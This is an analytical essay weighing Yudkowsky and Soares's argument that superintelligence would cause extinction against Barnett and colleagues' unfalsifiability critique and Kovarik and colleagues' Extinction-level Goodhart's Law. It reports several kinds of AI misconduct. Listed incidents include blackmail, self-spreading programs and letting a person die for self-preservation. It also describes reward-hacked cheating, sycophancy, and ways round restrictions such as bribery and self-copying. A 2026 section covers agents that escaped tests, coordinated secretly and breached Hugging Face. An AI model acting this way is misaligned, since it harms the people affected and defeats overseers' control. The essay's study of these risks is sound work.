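In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They expect that training would give such a system preferences nobody intended, and that people would die as a side effect of whatever it did to satisfy those preferences.

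Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that this is closer to theology than to science. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work and sells training material to AI developers, so they would lose a lot if governments stopped the development of superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. Their arguments should be checked carefully for that reason, but a financial interest doesn't show that they are wrong. Soares's institute, for its part, depends on donors who share its fears.

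The essay makes two charges, one much weaker than the other. The weaker charge is that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has testable consequences only for future superintelligent systems. Barnett and colleagues accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. In the terms used here, the charge is that the theory is untestable in practice. Even if it is correct, it gives no reason to think that the theory is false, but it does give a reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of it.

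The stronger charge is that the theory fits any result. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and have responded to each surprise by saying it was always compatible with their views. If so, their appeals to future conditions have become an empty excuse, like a dowser's appeal to clairvoyance.

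Taken by itself, the book's title is falsifiable in principle. If someone built a superintelligence and people were still alive fifty years later, that would contradict it. The test doesn't even depend on an idealised condition like frictionless ice. But if the claim is true, the test would kill everyone, leaving nobody to record the result. The claim's defenders could also make it unfalsifiable by saying after fifty years that the system was not superintelligent enough, or was biding its time, so they need to define superintelligence and set a time limit in advance.

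### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the decisive test can't come early. Before some point, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals. After that point, it must never try either, because it would succeed. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they write, "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap." Engineers can learn from failures in weak systems, but what they learn has to work the first time on a strong one.

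Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between the time before AI could take over the world and the time after. They say Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through similar intermediate stages, in which people can observe problems and correct them. That is how cars and aeroplanes became safer, and how language models became more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

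Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to captive dragons that will turn on their keepers once fully grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows how dragons mature, because dragons don't exist. That objection is fair, but the underlying point doesn't depend on the comparison. However gradually AI systems change, there is a first time that one could win, and all earlier observations are of systems that could not.

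Gradual progress helps if the problems also appear gradually, but they may not. The ball on the tilted board accelerated at the same rate on more and more slippery boards until it suddenly began to slip. A system that behaves well because it would otherwise be caught might likewise show no sign of trouble until it could escape punishment. This is only a possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that real systems are like this, and Barnett and colleagues that they aren't. The safety record of cars is weak evidence, because cars don't respond to being tested.

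Defenders of the book sometimes add that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. That is true, but physicists trust this prediction because they have watched vast numbers of such atoms decay. Most theories about an outcome also imply something about the path. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth in ten years can say where it should be next month.

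### The evidence from current models

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence about earlier systems. The book's website, in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, contrasts a system that deeply wants to help with one whose stranger drives happen to produce helpful behaviour under typical conditions. Both would be helpful most of the time, so only unusual cases can tell them apart. The cases that the two men list, as Barnett and colleagues summarise them, are:

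- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and wrote self-spreading programs;
- several models chose to let a person die in an invented scenario to save themselves;
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks;
- xAI's Grok produced antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler";
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update;
- chatbots drove some users to delusion and suicide.

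An example with invented numbers shows why unusual cases could matter so much. Suppose a model with good drives would pass a certain test of friendliness 99% of the time, and a model with strange drives 90% of the time. If someone thinks good and strange drives equally likely, seeing the model pass would raise her confidence in good drives from 50% to 52%, while seeing it fail would lower her confidence to 9%.

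Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use these systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. But a million good responses from one model aren't independent tests, because they all come from the same training. In a reply to the essay, the commentator S.K. adds that no present model could survive on its own or take over, so even one with hostile drives would have nothing to gain from trying. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that a system which acts nicely 95% of the time need not be "95 percent nice".

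These replies weaken the evidence from good behaviour, but they can't reduce it to nothing. Bayes' rule implies that

P(H) = P(H | E)·P(E) + P(H | not-E)·P(not-E).

The present probability of a hypothesis is a weighted average of its probability if some piece of evidence appears and its probability if it doesn't. So if blackmail by a model makes the theory of strange drives more probable, the absence of blackmail must make it less probable. Yudkowsky and Soares can't treat the failures as evidence and also say that a clean record would have left them just as confident. If a clean record would have made no difference, their confidence doesn't come from the failures, which only illustrate the theory.

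Barnett and colleagues also object that the behaviours on the list are human. Hitler was human, and people flatter, cheat and blackmail. They therefore think the list supports "human drives" over "alien drives".

Both sides can be right about this, because they make different comparisons. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the theory that AI systems have strange drives with the theory that it is easy to make them nice. Barnett and colleagues compare strange drives with human-like ones. The table uses invented probabilities for a harmful but recognisably human act such as blackmail.

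| Theory of a model's drives | Probability before | Chance of such an act | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably nice | 60% | 5% | 16% |
| Human-like | 20% | 50% | 53% |
| Alien | 20% | 30% | 32% |

The act makes alien drives more probable than before, and human-like drives more probable still. It then matters whether a superintelligence with human-like drives would be safe. Barnett and colleagues note in their essay that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, and argue that AI systems with similar morals should be just as acceptable. A reader of a repost of the essay called the question a red herring, because a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be a disaster.

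S.K. also disputes that the behaviours are all human. GPT-4o kept bringing up spirals and encouraged users to post about them, which has no obvious human counterpart. Grok called itself MechaHitler after its developer instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and few people would respond to that instruction in the same way.

The disagreement about the prior is probably more important than any of these cases. Barnett and colleagues compare a friendly AI system to a co-worker who brings home-made biscuits to the office. The biscuits could be poisoned, they argue, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. We are right to trust the co-worker, but we also have evidence in her favour, since office workers have had countless opportunities to poison each other and have hardly ever done it. We have no such record for AI systems that could take over.

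The two sides disagree about which comparison to start from. Yudkowsky and Soares start from evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could adjust only the genome, whereas gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like upbringing, and that children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest reliably grow up to condemn it. S.K. answers that children raised to condemn sex outside marriage don't reliably grow up to condemn it. Upbringing seems closer to how training works, but it gives more support to the forecast that training usually succeeds than to the forecast that it never fails badly.

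Whether the stronger charge is fair depends on how Yudkowsky and Soares treat results that go against them. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they respond to a seemingly encouraging result, which suggests that a model trained to be good in one way may become good in others. They answer that a language model moves between personas, and that what matters is the machinery that selects the persona. They also give an example of how a model's stated values can be a poor guide to what it does: ChatGPT would say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and would then encourage them itself.

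This reply has some substance because it points to something other people can check. It would be much more convincing if they also said what behaviour, or what findings from inside a model, would lead them to conclude that its persona-selecting machinery was good. The charge that their published answers fit any result is unproven, but they could have done more to rebut it.

According to a review in Lawfare, an American website on law and security, the book's thesis depends on three questions its authors perhaps can't settle: how hard it is to give an AI system the right goals, whether a system with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. If someone gives the pessimistic answer to each question a probability of 80%, assuming the pessimistic answers to the earlier ones are true, the probability of all three is 51%.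 The book's title implies much more confidence than that, but 51% is still a far higher risk than most people would accept from a new technology.

### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, extend it to *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*. The weak version is that almost any goal people might give a system would lead to human extinction if the system pursued it without limit. They take no position on whether this is true.

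They summarise the usual argument for it in four steps. First, people can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happy" and "alive" are hard to define in physical terms. Second, a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, people depend on those surroundings, so enough disruption would kill them. Fourth, restrictions won't contain a sufficiently powerful system.

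To illustrate the last step, they imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could bribe someone to act for it, copy itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or find some trick its makers never thought of.

The weak version is an idealised generalisation, because no real system can pursue a goal without limit. It can naturally be stated as the claim that, for virtually every goal, some amount of optimisation (the power to find and carry out whatever best achieves the goal) leads to extinction. This has the same form as the claim that a puck's loss of speed will be as small as you like if the ice is slippery enough. The necessary amount of optimisation may be unattainable, so the weak version is compatible with AI never harming anyone. If a powerful system pursued a goal and everyone survived, a defender could always say that a still more powerful one would have killed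 them.

A *quantitative* version would estimate how much optimisation is needed and how this depends on the goal, which would serve as an error bound. Suppose the estimate were that a certain kind of goal becomes deadly to people at level 50 on some agreed scale. If people survived level 60, the estimate would be refuted. If the estimate were true, developers would know that level 10 was safe. Nobody has such a scale or estimate, yet almost every practical decision about AI depends on the quantitative version. People who accept the weak version can still disagree completely about whether the next model is dangerous.

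Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a theoretical model would need in order to help. They use the example of Alice, who points a rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob, who says it will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't help them, however accurate it is about the rocket. In the same way, a model that can shed light on the argument about extinction must meet several conditions:

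- what people value must not be a built-in label, as it would be if the system simply had one action called "help" and another called "harm";
- the system must be able to take apart or alter almost anything in its surroundings;
- some outcomes must represent human extinction;
- there must be at least one of the four ways round restrictions, such as other agents that respond flexibly or the possibility of making copies;
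- whoever designed the model must have tried to make it reasonably accurate, which rules out chess as a model of war.

To prove anything, experts must also be able to find the best strategy in the model and show that it is the best. They can do this for small decision problems and some kinds of poker, but not for the real world, which meets all the other conditions. Each condition makes a model harder to solve, so a model that meets them all may be too complicated for proofs.

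The alternative is to experiment, but an informative experiment may require a powerful AI system, and building one would be dangerous if the risk is real. Kovarik and colleagues therefore fear that present scientific methods may be unable to show whether the risk is real. If they are right, the lack of a proof that AI will cause extinction is no reason for comfort or alarm, since nobody could have produced one even if the claim were true.

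Kovarik and colleagues may be too pessimistic, as they partly admit when they suggest dividing the problem into parts. Perrin didn't need one experiment that captured everything about atoms. Researchers can study whether AI systems exploit badly specified goals without giving those systems the power to kill anyone. Kovarik and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which an AI system, given points for hitting targets, went round in circles to collect points and ignored the race. Researchers can also study how systems respond to restrictions. But these studies can't show how the parts would work together in a system powerful enough to combine them.

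### Agents outside their authorised scope

Companies have since observed one of these parts outside the laboratory. In the July 2026 hack mentioned earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests that were set up wrongly. In both cases, the agents went beyond what their developers had authorised.

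METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August. It found that hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board. Their main motive seemed to METR to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares can say that this is what they warned of. The agents got round their restrictions, partly by working through other agents, to pursue something no one at OpenAI wanted. Developers found out afterwards, and with a more capable system they might have had no chance to respond.

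Someone who agrees with Barnett and colleagues can say that the agents had no alien goals. Developers train such systems to score well, and these agents focused on the scoring. Barnett and colleagues had already named this behaviour, known as reward hacking, among the most plausible future risks. Nobody died, and the companies found the faults and began to correct them, as with any other technology.

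METR's account of the motive hardly helps to decide between these readings. An agent that cares about its score has learned what training rewarded, which fits Barnett and colleagues' reading, but not what its developers intended, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's. The incidents are stronger evidence that developers can't yet reliably keep capable agents within set limits, because break-ins like these were much more likely if they can't than if they can. The incidents therefore support the last step of the argument about extinction for the restrictions that companies actually used, but they don't show how much more capable a system would have to be before a failure was fatal.

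Future incidents could be more informative if both sides stated their predictions beforehand. If Barnett and colleagues are right about learning from mistakes, agents should exceed their authority less often as developers correct each fault, even if the agents also become more capable. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, corrections should keep failing in new situations, and the failures should get more serious. Neither result would settle what a superintelligence would do, but each is more likely on one view than on the other, and people can look for both while mistakes are still survivable.
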